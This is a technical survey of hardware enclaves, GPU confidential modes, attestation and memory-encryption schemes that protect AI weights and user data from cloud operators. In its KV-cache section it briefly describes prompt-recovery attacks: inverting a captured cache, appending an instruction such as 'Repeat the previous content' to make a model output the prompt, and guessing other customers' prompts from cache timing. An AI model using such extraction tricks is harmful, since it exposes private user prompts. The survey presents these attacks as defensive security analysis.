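# Hardware enclaves and FPGA cryptographic accelerators for confidential AI training and inference

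## Protecting AI data and weights while they are being computed on

Confidential AI computation means training or running an AI model on a machine whose operator must not be able to read the data or copy the model. It is needed because large models run on expensive chips, which many organisations rent from cloud companies, and whoever administers a computer can ordinarily read everything in its memory. In hardware-based approaches, the processor isolates a region, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, from the machine's operating system and operators. Other approaches use forms of encryption that allow arithmetic on data without decrypting it. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, can be used for either.

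### Where ordinary encryption stops

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) sorts data into three states: at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use. Standard encryption protects the first two, so a stolen drive or a tapped network cable yields nothing readable. But an ordinary program cannot add or multiply encrypted numbers, so the machine decrypts the data into memory and keeps it there, usually along with the key, until the work ends. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out that during this time a cloud provider has unrestricted access to the memory of its customers' virtual machines (the software-defined computers it rents out, several to a physical server).

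Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. These operations need the actual values of both, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains, so inputs and weights are exposed while the network runs. The exposure has grown as organisations have moved processing out of their own data centres and given up direct control of it, a trend that the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* describes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance.

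The Confidential Computing Consortium uses the term "confidential computing" only for hardware-based enclaves that support attestation, in which the hardware signs a report identifying the device and the software running on it. Encryption that allows computation on encrypted data also protects data in use, but it falls outside this definition.

### Who hides what from whom

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patient records. An AI company owns the model, and a cloud company owns the machines. The hospital wants the records and summaries hidden from both companies. The AI company wants the weights hidden from the hospital and the cloud company. The cloud company has no secret of its own in the computation, but it wants to be able to show the other two that it cannot read theirs.

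Both the data and the weights are worth stealing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) describes health records taken from a cloud-hosted model and used to train a second one, which outsiders could then query to extract names, social security numbers and medical histories. For the weights, the paper puts training and fine-tuning costs alone at tens of millions of dollars. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) attributes both kinds of loss to an administrator with full privileges who inspects raw memory.

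Protecting a model's weights does not protect the data sent to it, or vice versa. If the cloud company decrypts the hospital's request before passing it into an enclave, the weights stay secret but the company can read the records. If the hospital runs the model on its own premises, the hospital becomes the operator, and only the weights need hiding. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat confidential data and confidential models as separate goals, each needing its own design. To evaluate a claim that a service is "confidential", one needs to know which asset it protects and from whom.

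Possible attackers go beyond the cloud company's staff. ANSSI lists other tenants whose programs share the physical server, people with physical access to it, and the chip manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. In the agency's view, ordinary virtual machines should already keep tenants apart, and enclaves add a second layer. The Consortium says confidential computing should address basic physical attacks, such as extracting the contents of memory modules or monitoring a bus, but ANSSI observes that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. This matters to the hospital because the cloud company owns the building that houses the server. No enclave protects against a manufacturer that leaks its own signing keys.

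### Enclaves, cryptography and FPGAs

Data enters an enclave encrypted. The processor decrypts it inside the protected boundary, computes on it at close to normal speed, and encrypts whatever leaves. Intel's SGX protects a single process, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the boundary to the accelerator. Chrapek and colleagues found that this mode reduced throughput by 4–8% on an H100. The user must trust the hardware and software that have to behave correctly for the protection to hold, which security engineers call the trusted computing base. Cloud operators remain partly within it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the commercial offerings as joint products of chip vendors and cloud operators, and ANSSI found that providers often insert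 their own firmware into a customer's confidential virtual machine. ANSSI concluded that the technology makes attacks harder but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

With software cryptography, users do not have to trust the server's hardware. In homomorphic encryption, a hospital can encrypt its query, the server computes on the ciphertext, and only the hospital can decrypt the answer. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute on data split among them so that none holds the whole. Both methods are slow. Chrapek and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption can slow computation by up to 10,000 times, with simple image recognition taking minutes, and they, as well as Pattern Labs and Anthropic, judged it unusable for language models in 2025. *Cerium* (2025) aims to speed up homomorphic inference by spreading it over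 several GPUs. In its threat model, the server holds the weights unencrypted, which does not help an AI company that distrusts its cloud provider. The length of the input and the number of generated tokens also remain visible. Homomorphic encryption alone does not prove that the server ran the right computation, whereas an enclave is meant to protect the code as well as the data.

An FPGA can play two different roles, depending on which circuit a file called a bitstream configures it to be. In the first, the circuit is either an enclave, which decrypts data inside the chip and works on it there, or an encryption engine, which sits beside a memory or a link and encrypts the data that passes. Secrets then exist in plain form on the FPGA, so the user must trust the chip, the bitstream and the procedure for loading it. In the second, the circuit accelerates homomorphic encryption by doing the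 heavy arithmetic on ciphertexts faster than a CPU would. This accelerator needs no decryption key, so a malicious one could return wrong answers but could not read the query. Both kinds of device appear in the literature as "FPGA acceleration for private AI", but a buyer cannot use a speed figure for one to judge the other.

### What an AI workload stores and sends

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference, which means running a trained model, has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and its speed is limited mainly by arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each step must read the weights from memory again, so memory speed is usually the limit. Users notice prefill as the wait for the first token and decode as the interval between later ones.

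The KV cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, so that the model does not recompute the prompt at each step. Its size per token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × vector length × bytes per number. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, 32 key-value heads and vectors of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, its cache takes half a megabyte per token, or about 500 megabytes for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The model's weights take about 14 gigabytes.

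The cache is user data, even though it looks like meaningless numbers. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) demonstrates three ways to recover the prompt from a captured cache. An attacker who knows the weights can run the calculation in reverse. An attacker with a copy of the model can try candidate inputs until the resulting cache matches. An attacker can also append an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" so that the model outputs the prompt. Other attacks don't require capturing the cache. Services save computation by reusing cache entries when two customers' prompts begin the same way, and *CachePrune* (2026) describes how a customer can send a guess at someone else's prompt and learn from a faster reply that the guess was right. Encrypting memory does not prevent this, because the information leaks through the service's normal interface.

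Training also produces a gradient for each weight, a number giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. In the common data-parallel arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs must then sum their gradients to keep the copies identical, an operation called all-reduce. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual ring version with three GPUs. Each GPU splits its gradients into three chunks and passes one to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that chunk and passes the result on. After two steps each GPU holds the finished sum of one chunk, and two more steps distribute the finished chunks to all the GPUs. With n GPUs there are 2(n − 1) steps, and every step sends data between chips.

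Those crossings matter because enclave designs treat the inside of the chip packages as trusted and the wires between them as untrusted. The measurements repeatedly involve two links, PCIe and NVLink. PCIe connects the CPU to a GPU and carries the weights when the model loads, then prompts, commands and generated tokens. NVLink connects NVIDIA GPUs to one another. It carries gradients in training, and in inference it carries intermediate results when engineers use tensor parallelism, which splits each of a model's layers across GPUs and needs all-reduces within every layer. A protected system must encrypt all this traffic, so a workload that rarely moves data off the chip has less overhead than one that communicates constantly.

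### Authenticated encryption

An attacker who cannot read an encrypted message on these links may still be able to flip bits in it, and a flipped bit in a weight or a command can change what the model does. Authenticated encryption detects such changes with a short tag, which the sender computes from the encrypted message and the secret key and attaches to the message. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

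AES-GCM is the usual form of authenticated encryption. To hide the data, it encrypts a running counter with the AES cipher and combines the resulting stream of random-looking bits with the message. Each block is independent of the others, so a GPU can process thousands at once. The tag used to detect tampering is harder to compute in parallel because it normally requires a chain of multiplications over the encrypted blocks, each needing the previous result. Lee and colleagues had to split this chain into shorter pieces to compute it efficiently on a GPU. Counter values must never repeat under the same key, since an attacker can compare two messages hidden by the same stream to learn about their contents. NIST issued its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) as part of a revision of the GCM standard, which had not reached a first draft by June 2026.

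A valid tag also does not prove that data is recent. An attacker who records an encrypted block of memory and its tag can later put both back and pass the check. Replay protection prevents this, normally with counters or a tree of hashes that records the current version of every block, but these records take up additional memory.

### Overhead, and the evidence for it

Overhead can mean either throughput lost as a share of unprotected throughput or latency added as a share of unprotected latency, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 9-billion-parameter model at 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it. Throughput fell by 33%, but each decoding step took 50% longer, which their table lists as 1.50×. A slowdown ratio is clearer for large overheads, because slowdowns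 of 10 and 100 times appear as throughput losses of 90% and 99%.

TDX's measured overhead also depends on the baseline. Chrapek and colleagues found it 5.5–10.7% slower than a bare machine but only 3.0–7.0% slower than an ordinary virtual machine. The lower range is the relevant one for a customer who would have rented a virtual machine anyway.

Most of the trustworthy performance figures come from on/off benchmarks, which run the same workload with protection enabled and disabled. These benchmarks are hard to control. Asad and Grunseid kept the disks, models and GPUs identical and changed only the GPU's confidential setting and the protected status of the virtual machine. An early run without these controls showed 16% overhead for a workload whose true overhead was 2%, because a previous test had left the GPU in a bad state. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which is a reason to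 look for replication. They state that they assume the security guarantee holds and measure only the overhead.

Researchers emulate protected hardware when it or its drivers are unavailable. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure training across several protected GPUs, but NVIDIA had not released compatible drivers, so they wrote GPU programs to do the encryption and tagging. On a single H100, their version came within 16% of the real confidential mode for image models and within 1.3% on average for language models. This is a reasonable check of the path between CPU and GPU, but it could not test the path between GPUs, where most of their reported slowdown arises and where, as they acknowledge, NVIDIA may use its own encryption circuits. Simulations model chips that may not exist. They can compare designs under equal assumptions, but the accuracy of their absolute numbers depends on those assumptions.

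An FPGA prototype can establish whether a circuit fits on a real chip and computes correctly at a given clock speed, but not what the same idea would cost in a data centre full of GPUs, particularly if the prototype ran a small model.

It is easier to show that a system is insecure than that it is secure. A design analysis such as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's can work out what a system would protect if every part behaved as specified. A successful attack shows that some part does not, at least for the versions tested and for an attacker with the same access, but a failed attack shows very little. ANSSI writes that researchers have regularly circumvented these protections in the ten years since they appeared, and advises users to plan for it.

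Deployed services show that a design can handle real traffic, but a lack of reported breaches is weak evidence that none occurred, and outsiders often cannot inspect what matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that customers have difficulty verifying limits on what a cloud company's own staff can access, and that for Amazon's Nitro system the assurance came from a third party's review. Some designs openly rely on trust for part of their security. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a sketch of early work, Anthropic says that methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators are not yet well established, and that it will meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines.

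## How CPU and GPU enclaves isolate, encrypt and attest

### Enclaves for one process and for a whole virtual machine

A CPU enclave uses both isolation and encryption because they stop different attackers. The processor checks every memory access and blocks software outside the enclave, even the operating system or hypervisor, from accessing the enclave's memory. Someone who taps the wires to the memory modules bypasses this check, so an AES circuit in the memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it when it returns.

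With Intel's SGX, the developer chooses which of a program's code and data go into the enclave. The operating system still schedules the enclave's code and assigns it memory, but can't read what is inside. *SoK* (Li, Yang et al., 2024), a survey of server enclaves, divides the trusted computing base into the manufacturer's part and the application developer's part. For SGX, the manufacturer's part includes the instruction set, the memory encryption engine, the microcode that checks memory accesses, and a few enclaves written by Intel, one of which signs attestation reports. The developer's part can be small, but fitting a program into SGX takes work. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) attributes SGX's limited adoption to complex development, poor software compatibility and performance overheads.

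Existing programs run unchanged in a confidential virtual machine because their operating system is inside the protected boundary with them. The hypervisor still allocates processor time and memory, but a trusted layer limits what it can do to the protected machine. Intel TDX uses a program called the TDX module for this. AMD SEV-SNP relies on firmware on the chip's security processor, and Arm CCA relies on a program called the Realm Management Monitor, with a firmware monitor beneath it. Unlike AMD's earlier SEV, SEV-SNP also protects memory integrity.

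This convenience enlarges the developer's part of the trusted computing base, which now contains a whole operating system, its drivers and any management tools inside it. For example, Schambach and colleagues note that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software many clouds use to deploy applications, can open a root session inside a confidential virtual machine with one command. The hardware does not prevent this, because the session runs inside the protected boundary. Still, Li and colleagues warn against ranking designs by size alone. Developers are writing small enclave operating systems in memory-safe languages, and most vendors keep their own code closed, so outsiders cannot measure its size.

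NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine, which holds the GPU's driver and encryption keys. A customer who uses it therefore trusts both NVIDIA and the CPU maker, as well as the guest operating system.

### One request to a confidential GPU

Suppose the hospital wants to send a patient record to a model in a TDX virtual machine with one H100, an NVIDIA Hopper-generation GPU. The operator first switches the GPU to confidential mode, a setting that the card stores and applies at its next reset. Several small processors inside the GPU then start in sequence, loading only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA has published only an outline of this process. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the rest from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. They released a first version of their analysis, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*,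 in 2025 and a conference paper, Gu, Valdez and colleagues' *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, in 2026.

A firewall in the GPU then blocks the host from protected GPU memory and from most control registers, which software uses to configure the device. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 0.02% did (1,042 locations), and almost all the others returned zero. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so outsiders cannot judge whether leaving those 1,042 locations readable is harmless. The scan did not test whether the host could write to them.

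When a virtual machine starts, the CPU computes a hash of the first software the machine loads, normally its firmware, and records it as a measurement. The firmware checks the operating system and applications that load later. The hospital can use the measurement only if it knows in advance what value to expect.

For CPU attestation, the virtual machine gets a report from the TDX module and passes it to Intel's Quoting Enclave on the host. This enclave signs the report with a key that Intel has certified, and Intel calls the signed report a quote. The hospital checks the signature against Intel's certificates and the measurements against its own list. In the general procedure that Li and colleagues describe, the report also contains the enclave's public key, which the hospital can use to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, where the cloud company cannot access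 it.

The GPU must prove its identity separately. The driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. They derive all their encryption keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys: six for the processor that manages the GPU, six for its security processor, and 32 for eight copy engines, which move data in and out. Each copy engine has four keys because it uses different ones for incoming and outgoing data, and for the operating system and user programs.

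A verifier program, usually in the virtual machine, then sends the GPU a random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The GPU returns a report with 64 records, each holding a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and from the firmware's measurements. Five certificates link that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. Finally, it downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the installed firmware and driver and compares them with the report.

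The driver accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" flag. The attestation software can set the flag, or a user can set it by hand, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions* release notes (2025). Whoever controls the virtual machine could therefore set it without checking the GPU. The hospital is protected from this only if the CPU's quote covers the software that performs the check.

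At this point the model's weights are still encrypted on disk, and the AI company should release their key only after both attestations succeed. In Schambach and colleagues' system, a key service runs in its own enclave. The user attests that service and gives it a list of permitted measurements. The virtual machine submits its own report and the GPU's, and receives a signing key. A module in the guest kernel then hashes the running AI application and signs the result, and the service sends the decryption keys only if this hash is also on the list. An administrator who opens a session in the virtual machine does not receive them. The system also disables memory dumps in the guest kernel, because an administrator could otherwise copy the keys from the application's memory. This defence depends on the guest kernel having no bug that the administrator can exploit.

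The virtual machine can now send the patient record to the GPU. By default the CPU lets no device read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver uses a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The CPU encrypts the record's tokens with AES-GCM in private memory and places the ciphertext in the buffer. A GPU copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each end counts messages and uses its own count when decrypting. If an attacker resends an old message, the count no longer matches and the tag check fails.

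The GPU computes on unencrypted data. If one of its compute units tries to access memory outside the protected region, the hardware blocks it and raises a fault. A copy engine encrypts the generated tokens before placing them in the bounce buffer. The virtual machine then decrypts them and returns them to the hospital over the encrypted connection. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory.

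### What NVIDIA encrypts on Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA's two generations differ mainly in the links between GPUs. On Hopper, a customer who needs several GPUs must take all eight in a server, along with the four switches that connect them. This mode, which NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not NVLink traffic. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for performance reasons. An attacker who intercepted NVLink traffic could therefore read or alter the gradients and intermediate results that the GPUs exchange.

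Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption circuits for NVLink, but customers could not use them at first. Nertney and Mandakolathur described an encrypted mode for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but NVIDIA supported only one per virtual machine, according to its release notes from the same month. A customer later confirmed on NVIDIA's forum, in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption under driver 590. *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (StorageReview, 2026) describes a rack-sized system from the following generation that encrypts every bus between its CPUs and GPUs.

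| Boundary | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's CPU memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Data over PCIe | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers as of driver 590 |
| Commands over PCIe | Contents encrypted, some metadata in plain form | Same mechanism, but Gu and colleagues did not test it |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted in hardware |
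| GPU memory inside the package | Isolated, not encrypted | Isolated, with no encryption listed in NVIDIA's 2025 release notes |

The H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, although descriptions of confidential GPUs disagree on this point. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that the GPU encrypts its memory. But the encryption engines they describe sit on the paths into and out of the GPU, and incoming data is decrypted before it is stored. NVIDIA's release notes support this reading. In them, NVIDIA states that traffic to external memory is encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the package, but makes no such statement for the H100 or B200. Because the H100's memory is unencrypted, the GPU can read weights at full speed during decode. The memory chips are stacked inside the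 same package as the processor, where common tools for tapping a bus cannot reach them. This protection depends on nobody opening the package, an attack that NVIDIA places out of scope.

Encryption keys also become less secure with use, because each encrypted message gives an attacker slightly more material to work with. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically. But NVIDIA's release notes list key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell and in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, and warn that an attacker with superuser access could record ciphertext and try to break it. In the eight-GPU mode, customers have to restart their virtual machines to get new keys.

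### Metadata, timing and signals left exposed

Gu and colleagues then examined six routes by which data and commands travel between the virtual machine and the GPU. They used a single H100 in a server with AMD SEV-SNP, tested two driver versions, and added monitoring code to the drivers to compare what was sent with what appeared in shared memory.

The driver controls the GPU by sending it commands through a shared queue. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 command types and found the contents encrypted but most of the surrounding metadata unencrypted. The host can therefore watch the status of commands. It can also change the pointers that mark the next command to read or write, and so might repeat, skip or reorder commands without decrypting them. Order matters for an AI model, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of accelerator enclaves, that checking each operation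 separately does not protect a network whose layers depend on one another.

A second route carries small blocks of memory between the driver and the processor that manages the GPU. Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 of these transfers over one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so the host could estimate a transfer's size by timing it.

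The commands that erase GPU memory are signed to prevent changes, but not encrypted. The completion signals have no protection, so an attacker on the host could tamper with them. This appears to be a hardware limitation, because the GPU's security processor can decrypt data but not encrypt it. The system that moves memory pages between CPU and GPU exposes similar signals and queue pointers, although signatures on the commands should stop an attacker from substituting new ones. Memory faults expose only a pointer that changes when a fault occurs, which Gu and colleagues rate as low risk.

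The most important route, which carries user data, model weights and GPU programs, remains largely unexamined because the relevant parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, are closed-source. Gu and colleagues intercepted calls to an encryption library and saw CUDA using the expected keys, but they had to label the rest of their account speculation. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. None of the gaps they describe exposes the plain text of a prompt or a weight. The gaps do show that PCIe encryption is a collection of separate mechanisms added to older software, so one item can be protected and another overlooked.

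### Attaching the GPU directly

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), part of the PCIe standard, would remove the bounce buffer. The virtual machine first has the device's configuration locked so that the host cannot change it. It then checks the device's certificates and measurements and admits the device if they are acceptable. After that, the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, while circuits at both ends of the PCIe link encrypt the traffic. The CPU continues to check that only the admitted device gets this access.

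TDISP saves a copy and the software encryption that goes with it. It protects commands as well as data, so programmers no longer need to decide which items to protect, a decision that Gu and colleagues identify as a source of omissions. But it also makes the GPU part of the virtual machine's trusted computing base. A malicious GPU can reach only the shared pages when a bounce buffer is used, whereas under TDISP faulty GPU firmware could also expose private CPU memory.

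TDISP requires a compatible CPU, GPU, firmware and driver, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP as an option for Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found that driver 590 still supported only bounce buffers. Linux support has arrived in stages. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a patch series submitted in December 2025, added link encryption but left the full process of assigning a device for later. In February 2026, Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM* proposed the locking and admission steps for AMD processors. These are the second of four planned phases, and direct access to private memory is part of the third. The equivalent Arm patches, *coco/TSM*, were still a request for comments in April 2026.

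### Fifty-one accelerator designs

NVIDIA's design is one of 51 that Wang and colleagues compare, most of them academic proposals published since 2022. They sort the designs by where the controlling component is. In 16 designs, it is privileged software or firmware on the CPU, which a cloud company can use with accelerators it already owns. In 31, including the H100, it is in the accelerator or in extra hardware attached to it. The other four divide control between the CPU and the accelerator side, and three of these are the Intel, AMD and Arm versions of TDISP.

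Of the 51 designs, 42 rely on a CPU enclave, so a flaw in the CPU's protection can also undermine the accelerator's. Source code is available for only 12, so the others are hard for outsiders to check or adapt to new hardware. Wang and colleagues found no support for attestation in 34 of the 44 accelerator devices that the designs use, and they credit only NVIDIA, Huawei and Graphcore with complete mechanisms. A user of the other devices may have no way to tell a genuine accelerator from an emulated one.

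Wang and colleagues also conclude that designers underestimate physical attackers. By their count, 30 of the 51 designs are exposed to attacks because they lack encryption somewhere in CPU memory, accelerator memory or the link between them. They rate the physical threat from missing encryption as minimal for memory stacked inside the accelerator's package, as in the H100. Separate memory chips on a circuit board are easier to probe, and many phones and other small devices share one such memory between the CPU and accelerator. The survey draws on leading conferences and a few industry designs, so its proportions are more representative of research proposals than of machines customers can rent.

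### Outside the guarantee

Even if every part works as specified, attestation only identifies the software that was loaded. An approved program that writes each prompt to an outside log will still produce a valid attestation report. Li and colleagues note that enclave designers make application developers responsible for bugs in their own code. The hospital therefore needs a reason to trust the measured code, such as published source that independent reviewers have read and can rebuild to get the same hash.

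An enclave also does not control what a model's answers reveal. A model fine-tuned on one hospital's records may reproduce them for another customer, and the prompt-guessing attack on shared caches still works. The host can also see when and how much ciphertext crosses the bounce buffer, so it may be able to estimate the length of a prompt or answer.

An enclave also does not guarantee that the service stays available. The cloud company can disconnect the network or cut the power, so both Li and colleagues and NVIDIA exclude such attacks from their threat models. Cutting the power should not expose the data, because the GPU's keys do not survive a reset.

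The most disputed exclusion concerns side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or shared parts of a processor. Li and colleagues report that makers of commercial enclaves typically exclude side channels arising from the processor's internal design. NVIDIA closes some side channels in confidential mode by disabling the GPU's performance counters and limiting the server's management controller to basic health information. The CPU can still leak information. Because the virtual machine holds the GPU's keys and fully controls its configuration, an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine through a flaw in TDX or SEV-SNP can reach the data on the GPU without attacking the GPU itself.

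## The memory cost of encryption and integrity checks

Unlike the H100, most CPUs and many accelerators keep their data in separate memory chips, which are easier to tap. To protect this data, a processor can add encryption, integrity tags and replay protection. The cryptographic calculations take little time, and most of the overhead comes from the extra records that the processor has to store and fetch.

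### Version numbers, tags and hash trees

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, describe the standard scheme, which uses the same counter-based encryption as AES-GCM. The chip divides memory into blocks, normally of 64 bytes, and gives each block a version number that goes up by one at every write. In place of a running counter, it encrypts the block's address and version number to produce the random-looking bits, or pad, that hide the data:

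ciphertext = data XOR AES(key, address ‖ version number)

XOR flips each bit of the data where the pad has a 1, and the symbol ‖ joins two numbers end to end. To decrypt, the chip computes the same pad and applies it again. It can compute the pad while the ciphertext is still on its way from memory, which hides most of the decryption delay.

The ciphertext takes no more space than the data, but the chip needs the version number to decrypt it. A general-purpose processor cannot predict how often a program will write to each address, so it stores the version numbers in memory too. SGX stores a 56-bit version number for each 64-byte block, which adds 11% to storage and memory traffic.

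The chip computes each integrity tag from the ciphertext, the address, the version number and a secret key. Including the address prevents an attacker from copying a valid block to another location. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an 8-byte tag on every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to memory traffic.

The chip also builds a hash tree to stop an attacker from restoring an old block together with its tag and version number. It groups the version numbers, typically eight at a time, gives each group its own version number, and uses that number to compute a tag over the group. It then groups the new version numbers in the same way, level by level, until a single root remains, which it stores on the chip. To restore an old version number, the attacker would have to change every level above it, including the root.

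Take 16 gigabytes of memory with eight version numbers in each group. The tree then has eight levels between the version numbers and the root, so checking one block can take ten extra reads:

| Protection | Record kept in memory | Storage added to 64-byte blocks | Extra reads if nothing is cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 56-bit version number | 11% | 1 |
| Integrity | 8-byte tag | 12.5% | 1 |
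| Replay protection | Hash tree over the version numbers | About 3% | 8 |

Processors avoid most of these reads by caching records they have already checked. Neighbouring blocks also share records, since one 64-byte read fetches eight tags. A program that reads memory in order therefore needs only about 27% more traffic, while one that reads scattered addresses can need several times as much.

### Choosing a block size

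Larger blocks need fewer tags for the same amount of memory. A full 16-byte AES-GCM tag adds 25% to a 64-byte block but only 0.4% to a 4,096-byte block. For the 14 gigabytes of weights in Llama 2 7B, the tags would take 3.5 gigabytes with 64-byte blocks and 55 megabytes with 4,096-byte blocks. This overhead grows with the amount of memory protected, unlike the fixed 700 megabytes that a B200 reserves in confidential mode.

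The chip has to read a whole block to check its tag, which is a drawback when blocks are large. Reading 64 bytes from a 4,096-byte block causes 4,112 bytes of traffic, compared with 80 bytes for a 64-byte block. Counting only data and tags, the large block saves traffic only when the program uses more than about 80% of it. Small writes to a large block also cause extra traffic, because the chip must read and check the whole block before it can compute a new tag.

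Large blocks suit a neural network's weights, which inference reads in long runs and never changes. They are wasteful for data such as a recommendation model's table of users and products, where each lookup fetches a short row from an unpredictable place. Wang and colleagues note that CPUs access memory 64 bytes at a time, while AI accelerators move kilobytes or megabytes of contiguous data. An accelerator that copies a CPU's memory protection therefore fetches many small records for each transfer.

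Larger blocks are not always better, even for neural networks. Accelerators divide a layer's data into tiles that fit in on-chip memory. In image networks, neighbouring tiles often overlap. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chip then reads and checks the shared data repeatedly. One layer may also write its output in tiles of one shape while the next layer reads it in tiles of another, so a block that fits within one of the first layer's tiles can span several of the second's.

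### SGX's small protected memory

Intel's original SGX used encryption, tags and a hash tree, but it could protect only 128 to 256 megabytes of memory. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) attributes this limit to the overhead of the tree and the counters. When an enclave needed more space, the system encrypted 4,096-byte pages and moved them to ordinary memory, then decrypted and checked them when they returned.

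Neural networks are a bad fit for this arrangement. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, takes 552 megabytes at four bytes per weight. It uses the weights in the same order for every image, so by the time it needs the first layer again, the later layers have pushed that layer's pages out of protected memory. Most of the model then has to move in and out for each image. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) cites slowdowns of 5 to 20 times for neural networks in SGX. Paging accounts for only part of the slowdown, since VGG16 still ran 1.61 times slower in the paper's simulation of a CPU enclave with unlimited protected memory. *TensorSCONE* (Kunkel, Le Quoc and colleagues, 2019), which adapted Google's TensorFlow software to run inside SGX, describes SGX's architectural limits as the main challenge.

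Intel later dropped SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation desktop and laptop processors but kept it on servers. Third-generation Xeon server chips can protect up to 512 gigabytes, at least 2,000 times as much as before. To make this possible, Intel removed the hardware integrity and replay protection. The newer chips encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a mode that uses the address but no version number, so they don't need to store counters or check an integrity tree.

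Shrivastava and Sarangi consider the server version far weaker. The processor still blocks other software from reading the enclave, but someone who can tamper with the memory itself can put old ciphertext back at the same address, and the processor will accept it. Researchers have since exploited this kind of weakness. For AI workloads, the change made enclaves large enough to be useful, but customers have to trust whoever physically controls the servers more.

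### Version numbers that never leave the chip

An AI accelerator can have replay protection without a tree because a neural network writes to memory on a predictable schedule. In MGX, Hua and colleagues replace the stored version numbers with two counters on the chip. The first counts the models loaded and provides the version number for all the weights. The second counts the inputs, and the chip joins it to a layer's number to get the version number for that layer's output. For example, when the accelerator processes its thousandth image, layer 5's output has the version number (1000, 5), and layer 6 uses the same number to decrypt it.

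In MGX, many memory blocks can safely share a version number because each block's encryption pad also depends on its address. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, the chip can process 2⁵⁶ inputs before it needs a new key. In training, the counter for the weights goes up with each update. An attacker cannot reach version numbers stored on the chip, so MGX does not need an integrity tree to protect them. It still keeps integrity tags in memory, but each tag covers as much data as the accelerator moves at once.

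The MGX preprint reports an overhead below 1% for both inference and training, compared with 20–30% for general-purpose protection. Hua and colleagues obtained these figures by simulating CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator for Xilinx FPGAs, together with its memory.

Several other designs use the same regularity. *TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposed protecting the accelerator's data without a tree. It keeps one version number for each tile in a table in the CPU's secure memory, but still stores a tag for every 64-byte block.

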